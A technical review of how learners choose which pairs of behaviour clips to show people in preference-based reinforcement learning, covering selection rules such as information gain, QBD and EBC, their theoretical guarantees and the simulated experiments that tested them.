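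Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Biyik and his co-authors explain that finding the query with the highest score is a hard optimisation problem with many local peaks, so a program usually finds a query that scores lower and is more informative than the best-scoring one. A better optimiser could therefore make volume removal perform worse. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives examples from a driving task and a tossing task in which volume removal selected options that were almost equally good or equally bad.

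The 2019 experiments compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated systems: an abstract linear system, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. The learner kept a distribution over the weights of a linear reward and picked each query from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance. Across 100 simulated users, the learned weights aligned with the true ones faster under information gain on all four systems. The users also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain's queries, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical clips no longer maximised its score, but information gain still performed better.

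The team then recruited 15 people for the car and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. The simulation participants then watched the behaviour that each rule had led to, and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The team skipped this step for the Fetch robot because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

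These results are good evidence against volume removal and for information gain, at least when a short list of features describes what people care about. The study did not include EBC, so the results don't show whether information gain is better than EBC. According to the formulas, EBC shares information gain's most important advantage, a score of zero for identical clips, but is more tolerant of questions that people would often get wrong.

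In 2017, Wirth and colleagues found no exhaustive comparison of selection rules in the literature. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, provide a broader comparison for neural network rewards. They tested three rules: information gain, the entropy of the predicted answer, and disagreement between sampled networks about the answer (QBD instead uses the distance between clips). They combined each rule with five ways of estimating the network's uncertainty, using simulated answers on 12 control tasks. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five.

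Over 60 queries, even information gain was clearly better than random selection with only three of the five methods. With the other two, including the fast method that Zhou and Biyik propose, the difference was not significant. That method also learned well from random questions, so a better selection rule had less room to improve it.

### What each rule costs

QBD takes much less computation than EBC. With ten runs of each policy, QBD needs 20 simulated clips per start state, and it can stop at the first pair that passes. EBC needs a prediction from every sampled policy for every candidate, and each prediction requires simulated clips from that candidate's start state. With 50 candidates, 100 policies and ten clips per policy, EBC needs 50,000 clips to choose one question. Wilson and colleagues report that EBC was about ten times slower overall but learned slightly faster on three of the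 four tasks.

Giving all the candidates the same start state would reduce the number of runs needed. The learner could run the 100 policies ten times each and use the 1,000 clips both as candidates and as the basis for every prediction. It could no longer compare start states within a round, which is a real drawback in tasks where most start states are useless.

Information gain and volume removal take as much computation as EBC when they use the same predictions. They take much less in methods that learn a reward, where each prediction requires one multiplication instead of a batch of simulations. In those methods, updating the distribution can take longer than choosing the query. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, a method based on Markov chains took about 780 minutes with information gain and 570 with random queries, while their own method took 12 and 10. Wirth and colleagues point to a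 different inefficiency in the 2012 method, which simulates clips and then discards every one that the person doesn't compare.

The delay also matters to the person, who has to wait between questions while the learner updates the posterior and searches again. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh note that participants in an earlier user study complained about this. They choose a batch of questions at once, favoring variety as well as high scores because the ten highest-scoring questions would be nearly the same. However, their method can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose the later ones.

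The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects many pairs of clips before asking for any preferences. It then picks a subset to show using D-optimal design, a statistical criterion for choosing the set of measurements that together give the most precise parameter estimates. Several people can then answer in parallel.

The learner can also use a score in bits to decide when to stop. *Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a cost, such as the value of the user's time, from each query's information gain, and proves that the learner should stop when every query's cost exceeds its information gain. The 2012 method has no such test.

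### When a high score picks a poor question

EBC and information gain both assume that the current posterior is accurate. If the sampler has missed a peak, the policies around that peak supply no clips or predictions, so the learner may underestimate the remaining uncertainty. Errors in the starting distribution cause a similar problem. Merker and colleagues found that when a robot starts from a distribution based on careless demonstrations, the first queries chosen by information gain go toward correcting those mistakes. Their corrected starting distribution improved the results by up to 30.8% when there were few queries.

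Both scores also rely on the answer model to identify easy questions. With a fixed σr, the model allows larger differences, and so more reliable answers, when the two clips are farther apart. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that a learner therefore favours pairs that are too far apart, since people also struggle to compare things with little in common. A viewer might find it hard to choose between a bicycle that spins in circles and one that falls over at once.

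Their answer model, like the 2012 one, assumes that a person prefers whatever is closer to an ideal, but its noise grows with the distance from that ideal. Applied to the 2012 distances, it would give

P(first clip preferred) = Φ( [d_j − d_i] / (σ₀ √(d_i² + d_j²)) )

where d_i and d_j are the distances of the two clips from the target policy and σ₀ sets the overall amount of noise. With σ₀ = 0.25, clips at distances 2 and 3.5 give a probability of 0.93, much as before. Clips at distances 40 and 41.5 give 0.54, whereas the 2012 formula gives 0.93 for these too. When Nadagouda and colleagues maximise information gain under their model, the best pair lies on either side of the current estimate, in the direction of greatest uncertainty, and is neither very close together nor very far apart. The same change would also stop the learner from giving credit to policies that resemble neither clip.

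A query can also be informative about details of the reward that don't affect the policy. An earlier CRED paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports that on a street-map task the method reduced the error in the learned reward by 97% compared with the best alternative, but raised the accuracy of the resulting policy by only one percentage point. The policy was already about 90% accurate before the first question, so most of what the learner found out about the reward had no effect on the route.

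One remedy is to score each query only by what it should reveal about the quantity the designer cares about. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) does this in medicine, where clinicians compare possible outcomes for a patient. Its rule picks the comparison that should reveal most about the effect of a treatment, averaged over the patients who might receive it, rather than about the clinicians' preferences in general. For the bicycle, the corresponding quantity might be how the policy steers in the states it passes through during a full ride. A query about recovering from a lean that a good rider never reaches would then score close to zero, even if the remaining policies responded to that lean in completely different ways.

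## What theory promises about choosing queries

Wilson and colleagues prove nothing about how many answers QBD or EBC needs. For QBD, they point to the guarantees for query by committee, the older technique it adapts. Freund, Seung and colleagues proved the most general of these in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997), but under conditions that clip comparisons mostly don't meet.

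### The committee theorem

A query-by-committee learner looks for a rule that labels every example 0 or 1. For each example that arrives, it randomly draws two rules that fit all the labels it has received so far, and asks for the example's label only if the two rules disagree. After a long enough run of agreements, it stops asking and labels new examples with a randomly drawn rule that fits the labels it received.

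The theorem has six assumptions.

- The target belongs to a known class of rules, and chance picks it from a prior that the learner knows.
- Every answer is correct.
- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the learner's accuracy is measured on that same distribution.
- The learner can draw exact random samples from the rules that still fit.
- The class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.
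- Whatever the earlier answers were, the next question has an expected information gain above some fixed g > 0.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up mislabelling new examples with probability below ε, after fewer than

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) × ln(4m₀/δ)

questions. Here m₀ is a limit on the number of examples the learner looks at, and it grows slightly faster than 1/ε. Since only its logarithm enters n₀, extra accuracy costs few extra questions. With d = 10, g = 0.672 and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows about 3,700 questions for an error rate of 1% and about 4,100 for 0.1%. With randomly chosen examples, the error typically falls only in proportion to the number of labels.

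In the proof, the learner gains less and less information from random examples as it improves, because it can already predict most of their labels. Each question it asks still yields at least g bits on average, so it must reject longer and longer runs of examples between questions. The chance that two randomly drawn rules disagree about an example is also the chance that one of them mislabels it, so a long run of rejections is evidence of accuracy.

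The last assumption is the hardest to establish. Freund and colleagues prove that g ≥ 0.672 bits, in any number of dimensions, for an idealised problem in which each question cuts the space of rules with a randomly placed plane. For perceptrons, which answer 1 on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and 0 on the other, the proven lower bound on g shrinks exponentially with the dimension. In 16 dimensions it is about 0.00015 bits, even if earlier answers have confined the target to within 26 degrees of a known direction. The theorem's upper limit on the number of questions is then in the tens of millions.

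### Why it does not cover clip comparisons

The 2012 answer model allows mistakes, so no answer completely rules out a policy. The proof therefore can't rely on a shrinking set of consistent rules. Freund and colleagues listed noisy answers as an open problem.

Clip comparisons also lack a fixed supply of examples. QBD builds its queries from policies in the current posterior, so the distribution of queries changes after every answer. Freund and colleagues had a practical reason for filtering a natural stream of examples, because an earlier attempt to train a recogniser of handwritten characters on constructed queries had produced many images with no recognisable character. The designer's start-state distribution gives some protection against a similar problem with clips, but the policies still determine what happens next.

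After a long run of rejections, a committee learner stops, because the run is evidence that it has finished, whereas QBD shows the person the most different pair it found and continues.

The assumption of exact sampling also fails, because the 2012 sampler uses simulated estimates of the posterior. The theorem allows more error in the prior. If the true probability of any set of rules is at most λ times what the learner assumes, the number of questions rises only by a term that grows with log λ. However, a target outside the policy family has an assumed probability of zero, so no λ is large enough.

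Finally, no g above zero exists, because QBD can select queries that provide no information, such as the one about the garden robot's two routes. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only that the learner could predict the person's answers to typical queries, not that its policy could perform a task such as riding a bicycle.

### What fifty answers can reveal

However the queries are chosen, a yes/no answer carries at most one bit on average, so 50 answers can single out one of at most 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) equally likely candidates. A grid with ten values for each of 16 parameters has 10¹⁶ points, too many for 50 answers to distinguish. Picking one point from the same kind of grid for the bicycle's 100 parameters would take at least 333 answers.

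The table shows the best case for 50 answers, assuming the posterior stays roughly bell-shaped and the information spreads evenly over the parameters. The prior standard deviation is 1.41 for each parameter. The rows without redundant directions exclude changes to the softmax weights that never affect behaviour.

| Policy | Dimensions | Bits per dimension | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
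| Mountain car | 16 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| Mountain car, without redundant directions | 8 | 6.3 | 0.02 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Bicycle, without redundant directions | 80 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Fifty answers could therefore locate a mountain car policy fairly precisely, but would leave the bicycle's parameters almost as uncertain as before. Mistakes further reduce the maximum information the answers can carry. If the person errs 16% of the time, as the model predicts when two clips differ by one σr, each answer carries at most 0.37 bits, and 50 answers carry at most about 18 bits. If the person errs on 5% of even the easiest questions, 50 answers carry at most about 36 bits.

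The learner can find a good policy without locating the target, because many parameter settings may behave acceptably. After n yes/no answers, a learner that makes no random choices can return at most 2ⁿ different policies. If each policy is acceptable for one in a thousand possible targets, the policies available after nine answers cover at most about half of the targets, and those available after ten might cover them all. The minimum number of answers depends on how rare acceptable policies are, which the number of parameters doesn't determine.

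### Choosing one question at a time

EBC and information gain are greedy methods, which pick the best next question without accounting for the questions that could follow. A complete plan for 50 questions would have to specify the next question after every possible sequence of answers, about 10¹⁵ questions in all. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which greedy choice is nearly as good as the best such plan.

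The condition is a form of diminishing returns. Write Δ(e | ψ) for the expected benefit of asking question e after the questions and answers in ψ. A measure of benefit is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ and possibly more. In other words, learning more never makes an unasked question more valuable. If Δ is also never negative, a greedy learner achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the expected benefit of the best plan with the same number of questions. With twice as many questions it achieves at least 86% of what the best original plan would. A learner that searches only a random set of candidates, as EBC does, may miss the best question. If it always finds one at least half as good, the guarantee drops to 39%.

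Neither EBC nor information gain meets the condition. Suppose policy A has a probability of 90%, policies B and C have 5% each, and answers are free of error. A question that separates C from A and B has an information gain of 0.29 bits and an EBC of 0.19. If the answer to another question then rules out A, the same question separates two equally likely policies, and both scores rise to 1. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that the selection scores commonly used in reward learning generally lack the property.

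Volume removal has this property, provided the learner measures the weight removed as a share of the original total and does not rescale after each answer. In the example, the expected removal falls from 0.095 to 0.05 once A is gone. But two identical clips maximise this score. A learner that showed the person identical clips 50 times would score as well as any plan and learn nothing, so the 63% guarantee does not ensure that the queries are useful.

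### Guarantees when answers are noisy

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) convert a noisy problem into one without noise. They replace each hypothesis with several copies, one for each possible pattern of mistakes. Each copy predicts its answers with certainty, and the learner only has to find out which hypothesis the true copy came from.

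Greedy rules that work well without noise can fail on problems of this kind. Suppose there are 100 equally likely copies, of which the first 99 belong to one hypothesis and the last to another, and question t asks whether copy t is the true one. Question 100 immediately identifies the correct hypothesis. But a rule that maximizes the probability eliminated gives every question the same score, so it may take 50 questions on average to finish. Choosing questions by information gain about the hypothesis avoids this problem, but does badly when several questions are useful only in combination.

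The alternative, EC², draws a line between every two copies that belong to different hypotheses and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the copy at either end. The learner asks the question that is expected to cut the most weight, and the weight cut is adaptive submodular. Golovin and colleagues concluded that the expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the rarest copy.

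That conclusion relied on a general theorem by Golovin and Krause, but Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in its proof in 2017. The corrected theorem squares the factor. With 1,000 equally likely copies, the guarantee weakens from about 15 to about 220 times the lowest cost. Golovin and Krause left open whether the original factor holds.

Even the original factor is no use for the kind of noise in the 2012 model, where each answer can be wrong independently. With N questions, there are 2ᴺ patterns of mistakes, so the rarest copy has a probability of at most 1/2ᴺ and the factor is at least 1.39N + 1. The learner could do better than that by asking all N questions. The bound is informative when mistakes follow a few known patterns, such as the different sets of symptoms that one disease can cause.

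Another difficulty is that noisy answers may never identify the target. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some lines can then remain uncut even after every test. Golovin and colleagues had dealt with this by requiring only that the learner reach the decision it would make after all the tests. That standard is hard to apply to clip comparisons, which have no finite list of tests.

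Their experiment is closer to the 2012 problem than their theorem is. It tested which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between two lotteries, by asking for preferences between pairs of them. In 1,000 simulated cases with noisy answers, a fast approximation of EC² identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain, which beat random questions. Three other rules did significantly worse than random. One of them picks the question with the least predictable answer, which ranks questions with two possible answers in the same order as volume removal. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the EC² approximation. These results support taking noise into account when choosing questions, but they don't favour one score for every problem.

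### The best next step

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues proved a result about choosing questions by the quality of the behaviour they lead to. EU(u) is the expected utility of behaviour u under their learner's distribution over utility weights. Two quantities measure the value of showing the person behaviours u₁ and u₂.

- The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the expected utility of whichever behaviour she picks, after the learner has taken her answer into account:

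  EUS = Σᵢ P(she picks uᵢ) × EU(uᵢ after that answer)

- The expected posterior utility (EPU) replaces the behaviour she picks with the best one available anywhere:

  EPU = Σᵢ P(she picks uᵢ) × max over u of EU(u after that answer)

EPU is what the learner would like to maximise, since it measures how good a behaviour the robot could return once it knows the answer. But calculating it means solving two control problems for every pair of behaviours considered, whereas EUS needs none. Without noise, the two have the same maximum. Under the noise model of Akrour and colleagues,

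best EUS ≥ best EPU − L, with L ≈ M/19.64

where M is the largest difference in utility that a person could get the wrong way round.

The constant comes from the expected loss due to wrong answers. If the utilities differ by z, a wrong answer loses z, so the expected loss is z times the error rate. Mistakes become rarer as z grows, but each one loses more utility. The expected loss peaks when z is about 0.28M, where the error rate is 18% and the expected loss is 0.051M, or M/19.64. With M = 1/2, the gap is at most 0.025, on a scale where two utilities can differ by up to 1.4 if each behaviour's state-visit frequencies add up to one. The same calculation for a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ gives a largest expected loss of about 0.17σ.

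The theorem covers only one step, because both quantities measure how good the chosen behaviour will be immediately after the next answer. If a question barely improves the current choice but makes a later question decisive, neither quantity counts that later benefit. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much worse a robot that follows EUS for 50 questions could do than one that planned all 50.

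It also assumes that the learner finds the best pair. In practice, the robot always compares a new behaviour with the best one so far, so the person doesn't have to watch two new ones. Akrour and colleagues justify this partly by a result for error-free answers. If the learner first picks the behaviour with the highest expected utility and then the best partner for it, the pair's EPU is at least 75% of the highest possible.

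### A bound for a whole run

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on the policy a learner returns after K questions. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), starts with N existing comparisons, then repeats four steps.

1. Draw two models from the posterior, each consisting of a reward function and a set of transition probabilities.
2. Compute the best policy for each model.
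3. Run each policy for one episode and ask the rater which trajectory is better.
4. Update the distributions over rewards and transitions.

At the end, it computes a policy from the most probable model. The bound applies to the policy's simple regret, which is how much less reward it earns on average than the best policy. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret is at most

√( 20 δ₂ S²AH³ ln(2KSA/δ₁) / [2K(1 + ln(SAH/δ₁)) − ln(SAH/δ₁)] )

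with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁. The factor δ₂ depends on the existing comparisons and gets smaller as N grows and the rater becomes more reliable. Apart from logarithms, quadrupling K halves the bound.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the best policy has some chance of reaching every state, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It treats the rater's competence as two known parameters, λ for how accurately she knows the true weights and β for how consistently she acts on what she knows. It also assumes that the learner updates its distributions exactly and computes the best policy for any model.

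Even for tiny problems, the bound becomes informative only after many questions. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, no policy can fall short by more than 20. If the existing comparisons don't help (δ₂ = 1) and δ₁ = 0.05, the bound drops below 20 only after about 71,000 questions.

On the other hand, the bound seems to overstate how much existing comparisons help. If the rater errs at most 20% of the time, 200 comparisons shrink the bound by a factor of more than 300,000 under the printed formula for δ₂, however many states there are. But 200 pairs of trajectories pass through at most 400 states at each step. If thousands of states are equally likely at some step, the comparisons can't show which action is best in the states they miss. The formula seems to need a stronger condition on how well the data cover the states.

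Agnihotri and colleagues tested the bootstrapped version of PSPL on the mountain car and on RiverSwim, a chain of states in which the agent has to swim against a current. PSPL beat two earlier methods, but one of them had received none of the 1,000 existing comparisons that PSPL started with. More comparisons and a more competent rater both reduced PSPL's regret. For image generation, they used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of generated images, and treated the steps that produce an image as a trajectory. In the examples they show, PSPL's images earned higher rewards than those of one of the earlier methods.

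Like QBD, PSPL draws two hypotheses from the posterior and shows the person how each behaves. But QBD draws policies directly, while PSPL draws models and has to solve each one to get a policy. QBD also relies on a simulator that can start in any state and produces short clips, whereas PSPL runs whole episodes and learns the transition probabilities as it goes. PSPL has no disagreement threshold, so it asks about every pair it draws.

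The theorem is therefore most relevant to QBD when the threshold hardly matters, as with the bicycle if the distances use raw action values. Even then it doesn't apply, because the 2012 method has continuous states and no reward model. But it suggests that drawing both policies from the posterior can be enough for a learner to converge on a good policy, without any further selection.

### Parameters or behaviour

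Most of these scores reward a learner for reducing its uncertainty, whether or not that improves its behaviour. In 1997, Freund and colleagues gave an example in which equal reductions in uncertainty lead to very different error rates. The target consists of two unknown thresholds between 0 and 1, and each question tests one of them. Halving the range of either threshold yields one bit, so both choices have the same information gain. A learner that asks 20 questions about one threshold gains 20 bits and still mislabels about 17% of examples. If it divides the questions equally between the thresholds, it gains the same 20 bits but mislabels only 0.03%.

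Query by committee avoids this because it filters random examples, and once it has estimated one threshold well, most of the remaining disagreements concern the other. EBC only partly avoids it. EBC ignores parameters that never affect an answer, but it doesn't discount information about how the policy behaves in rare situations.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what should count as two hypotheses being alike. Their measure f(w, w′) is high when reward weights w and w′ lead to similar behaviour, and the learner asks the question Q that maximises

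Σ_q E[ P(q | Q, w) × P(q | Q, w′) × f(w, w′) ] / P(q | Q)

Here q is an answer, P(q | Q) is the probability the learner assigns to it, and w and w′ are hypotheses drawn independently from the current distribution. The formula gives the expected similarity of two hypotheses drawn after the answer is known. For one choice of f, it reduces to information gain.

For example, suppose the garden robot has four equally likely policies, which combine two traits: which side of the flower bed it takes, and which way it turns in a corner of the garden that it never visits on a delivery. Answers about the flower bed are truthful 90% of the time, and answers about the corner are always truthful. Information gain is 0.53 bits for the flower bed and 1 bit for the corner, and EBC is 0.8 and 1, so a learner maximizing either would ask about the corner. If f is 0 when two policies take the same side of the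 flower bed and −1 when they don't, the score is −0.18 for the flower bed and −0.5 for the corner. The learner then asks about the flower bed, which has the higher score.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f in settings where the queries come from one domain but the learned reward is used in another. In a synthetic task, the reward weighted 15 features whose distribution differed between the two domains. In a feeding task, the learner used comparisons of one robot arm's movements to learn where a different model of arm should hold a spoon. In a text task, it learned about writing quality from comments in a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. All three versions beat information gain in every task, and they report improvements of up to 85%.

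Programs answered all the questions, and the learner had data from the domain in which it would be graded, data that information gain doesn't use. The learner was graded on the same measures that the versions of f were built to improve. The results are strong evidence that a known goal should influence the choice of questions, but weaker evidence about what happens when the designer picks the wrong f. In the text task, for instance, one version of f eventually did better than another on the measure the other was built to improve.

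If the expected similarity is adaptive submodular and never expected to fall, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement. Ellis and colleagues don't show that any of their three measures meets both conditions.

The 2012 method could use the same score with few additions, since it already has a distance between clips. For example, f(θ, θ′) could be minus the expected distance between the clips that the two policies produce from the states visited in a full run of the task. These distances don't depend on the candidate question, so the learner could calculate them once after each answer, for all 4,950 pairs in a sample of 100 policies, and reuse them for every candidate.

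## What the four simulated tasks showed

No theorem covers QBD or EBC, so the evidence for them is experimental. Wilson and colleagues compared both rules against random query selection on four standard reinforcement learning benchmarks.

### Tasks and protocol

| Task | Goal | Policy parameters | Clip length in steps | Reward hidden from the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing a two-link robot, powered only at the hip, up into a balanced handstand | 12 | 10 | Penalty proportional to the foot's distance from its target position |
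| Mountain car | Drive an underpowered car out of a valley to the top of a steep hill | 16 | 10 | Penalty for every step taken to reach the top |
| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart and keep the cart in place | 12 | 10 or 20 | Penalty for tilting the pole and for leaving the midpoint |
| Bicycle | Stay upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 | Penalty proportional to the lean, plus a fixed penalty for falling |

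For each task, Wilson and colleagues designed a nearly optimal target policy by hand and used a program to simulate the expert. The program drew each answer at random from the probabilities the answer model gives for that target, and the learner saw only the answers.

The researchers evaluated the learner by estimating the return of its MAP policy, which is the average total reward the policy earns in a full run of the task. They plotted this return against the number of queries for QBD, EBC and the random baseline, which draws both policies from the prior.

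The paper contradicts itself on two details. According to the text, each curve averages 20 runs and cart-pole clips last 10 steps, but the figure caption gives 50 runs and 20 steps. Averaging 20 runs instead of 50 makes the chance error about 1.6 times as large, which matters when two curves are close together. Clip length affects how often the simulated expert errs. With σr at 1, if one clip is closer to the target by 0.1 per step, the expert errs 16% of the time over 10 steps and 2.3% over 20.

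The text also omits the cart's position from its list of state variables, although the reward penalises movement away from the midpoint. If the list is complete, neither the policy nor the distance between clips depended on the cart's position.

### Results

The learner succeeded in all four tasks regardless of how it chose its queries. Active selection made the largest difference in the mountain car and cart-pole tasks. In the mountain car task, the random baseline needed more than 500 queries to match EBC's performance with 50. If a person takes four seconds to answer each query, EBC would save about half an hour, minus any extra time spent waiting for the next query.

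In the acrobot task, the random baseline needed only about 25 queries to find the target, so active selection hardly helped. EBC did slightly better than QBD in every task except the bicycle, where the three curves were difficult to tell apart.

The return measures success at the task, and a policy can match the target's return without resembling the target. The returns therefore don't establish that the learner learned the target policy, which is how Wilson and colleagues describe these results. By the bit count in the previous section, even a coarse estimate of the bicycle policy's 100 parameters takes at least 333 answers, so a learner that rides well after fewer has found one of many good policies without identifying the target's parameters.

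### Why selection helped in only two tasks

Wilson and colleagues attribute the large gains in the mountain car and cart-pole tasks to the plateaus described earlier. Policies drawn from the prior often behaved alike, so the random baseline produced clips that were hard to distinguish and similar queries over time, while QBD and EBC generated more varied ones.

The researchers infer that random queries quickly become less informative. Each new answer adds less because the learner gets better at predicting the answers to such pairs. The pairs themselves don't get worse, since the baseline draws each one independently from the same prior.

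To explain the bicycle result, Wilson and colleagues point to the long clips and the choice of start states. When the bicycle starts close to balance, a 300-step clip easily separates poor riders from better ones, and better riders are not rare in the prior, so random pairs were already informative. They add that active selection had also failed to beat random selection in earlier work on logistic regression, a standard classification method.

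These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not vary the clip length or the start states within a task. Running the bicycle task with 10-step clips, or with starts from any position, would show whether active selection becomes useful. If the explanations are right, a designer who knows which start states are useful can get much of the benefit of active selection by starting clips from those states.

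### An expert that fits the learner's model

The simulated expert answered queries with the same formula that the learner used to interpret the answers. The learner therefore had the right distance measure and noise scale, and the policy family it searched contained the target. Only the prior could have been wrong, because the researchers designed the targets by hand instead of drawing them from its bell curve.

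Testing the method where its assumptions hold is a reasonable first step, because a method that fails there would probably fail elsewhere too. The results show that the sampler can find good policies from answers alone, but not how quickly performance declines when a person judges clips differently from the formula.

In the mountain car task, the reward subtracts the same amount at every step until the car reaches the top, so two 10-step clips that both end before then earn the same total. An expert who judged by the reward within the clips would call nearly every query a tie, and one who judged by progress towards the goal might often prefer the wrong clip, because the car sometimes has to move away from the goal to build up speed. The simulated expert avoided both problems by comparing each clip with what the target policy would have done. The largest reported benefit of active selection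 came from this task, where real viewers might struggle to answer the queries at all.

Some of this would have been easy to test. All four tasks have a known reward, so a second program could have answered the queries according to reward while the learner kept its distance formula. Other programs could have ignored the actions when answering, or used a noise scale of 3 while the learner assumed 1.

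A program that answers from the reward is an imperfect substitute for a person. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips and could see each clip's total reward as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The 2012 model could represent a preference for graceful movement if the target policy moved gracefully, but its distance formula might not match people's sense of grace.

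Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that answered from the true reward. On simulated robots, human answers were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on a four-legged robot, where people did better than the program, apparently because they were following instructions to favour an upright posture. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of program answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program answers. Each human result came from a single run, and the learner was estimating a reward. The figures therefore give only a rough idea of how much a simulated expert might overstate a method's performance, and a distance-based learner could do worse with human answers than these figures suggest.

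In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) observes that most benchmarks for learning from preferences still use simulated experts. He considers this understandable because it makes experiments reproducible, but notes that little is known about how well simulated experts match real users.

### Two effects in one comparison

Unlike the random baseline, QBD and EBC draw policies from the posterior and filter the resulting trajectory pairs. The experiments can't show how much each difference contributed.

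| Method | Source of the two policies | Pairs shown to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Prior | Every pair drawn |
| Missing baseline | Posterior | Every pair drawn |
| QBD | Posterior | The first pair that differs enough |
| EBC | Posterior | The highest-scoring pair in a set of candidates |

The missing baseline would draw a start state, sample two policies from the current posterior, run each policy once from that state, and show the clips. If it matched EBC in the mountain car task, the learner would not need a selection rule there. If it did as badly as the random baseline, the gains over random would be due to the selection rules.

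A simple example shows that posterior sampling alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the mountain car task. Suppose a policy has one parameter, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each clip reveals its policy's value, and the person always picks the clip whose value is closer to her target. From her answer, the learner can infer which side of the midpoint between the two values her target is on.

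If the learner draws both values at random from the remaining range, each answer provides 0.87 bits of information on average, and ten answers typically narrow the range to about 1/400 of its original width. The best selection rule would always split the range in half and gain 1 bit per answer, which saves only about one query in eight. If the learner instead keeps drawing both values from the original range, most midpoints soon fall outside the remaining range, and those answers provide no information. Reaching the same precision then takes several hundred queries.

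The example has no plateaus, however. In the mountain car task, two policies from the posterior might still behave almost identically, and QBD's threshold would screen out such pairs, so selection could matter more there than in the example.

The bicycle task may have come close to including the missing baseline, since QBD hardly filters its pairs there if the distances use raw action values. QBD did about as well as EBC, but the prior-based baseline also did well, so this task can't separate the two effects either.

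*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) is an example of a better design. It compares active and random sampling in simulation with the rest of the system fixed. A second experiment uses the same active sampling for every competing method, so any remaining differences come from the kind of feedback each method uses.

### The criticisms of 2017

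Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the feedback in the 2012 experiments came from the learner's own Bayesian model. They were unsure whether the method could extend to complex tasks or work with real human answers.

Wirth and colleagues called the comparison of QBD and EBC "limited" because it covered only the two rules that the paper proposed. They also criticised the wider field for testing mostly on toy problems without a common evaluation framework. Papers that used the same task often changed its noise, features or permitted actions, so their results were usually not comparable. They reported in their survey that leading methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences on such problems. The 25 random queries for the acrobot fall within that range and the 50 EBC queries for the mountain car slightly above it, but the setups differ too much to rank the methods.

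According to the survey, methods that search directly for policy parameters typically suit policies with fewer than 100 parameters. The policy for the bicycle task had exactly 100, so it was already near that limit.

The closest later test with human answers is of DPPO, the 2023 method described earlier. DPPO neither keeps a posterior nor chooses its queries, so the test doesn't show how the full 2012 method would perform with human answers.

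### Later comparisons of active and random selection

Christiano and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects in their own system, which learns a reward. It normally generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and selected those on which three reward estimates disagreed most. In one experiment, they instead chose clips at random from the agent's behaviour during training. They found that the selection rule impaired performance in some tasks.

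In another experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still behaved poorly. This hurt performance far more. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. A program answered the queries in both experiments. In this system, then, showing clips of the agent's current behaviour mattered more than picking the most uncertain pairs. If the same holds for the 2012 method, posterior sampling may account for much of its advantage over the random baseline.

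Akrour describes a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. It chooses queries at random from the agent's most recent trajectories and outperformed the methods it was compared with. Akrour objects that picking pairs by disagreement explores too much, since a learner doesn't need an equally accurate reward everywhere. But he also wonders whether people would find clips from recent trajectories hard to rank because the behaviour in them is so similar.

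*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made the equivalent comparison for language models. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons of its own answers without fitting a separate reward. Both the active and the random method drew pairs from the current model's answers and had the same labelling budget. The active method chose the prompts on which the model's output was most uncertain, then pairs of answers with very different implicit rewards under the model.

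Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, active selection did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because the current model's answers are already informative enough.

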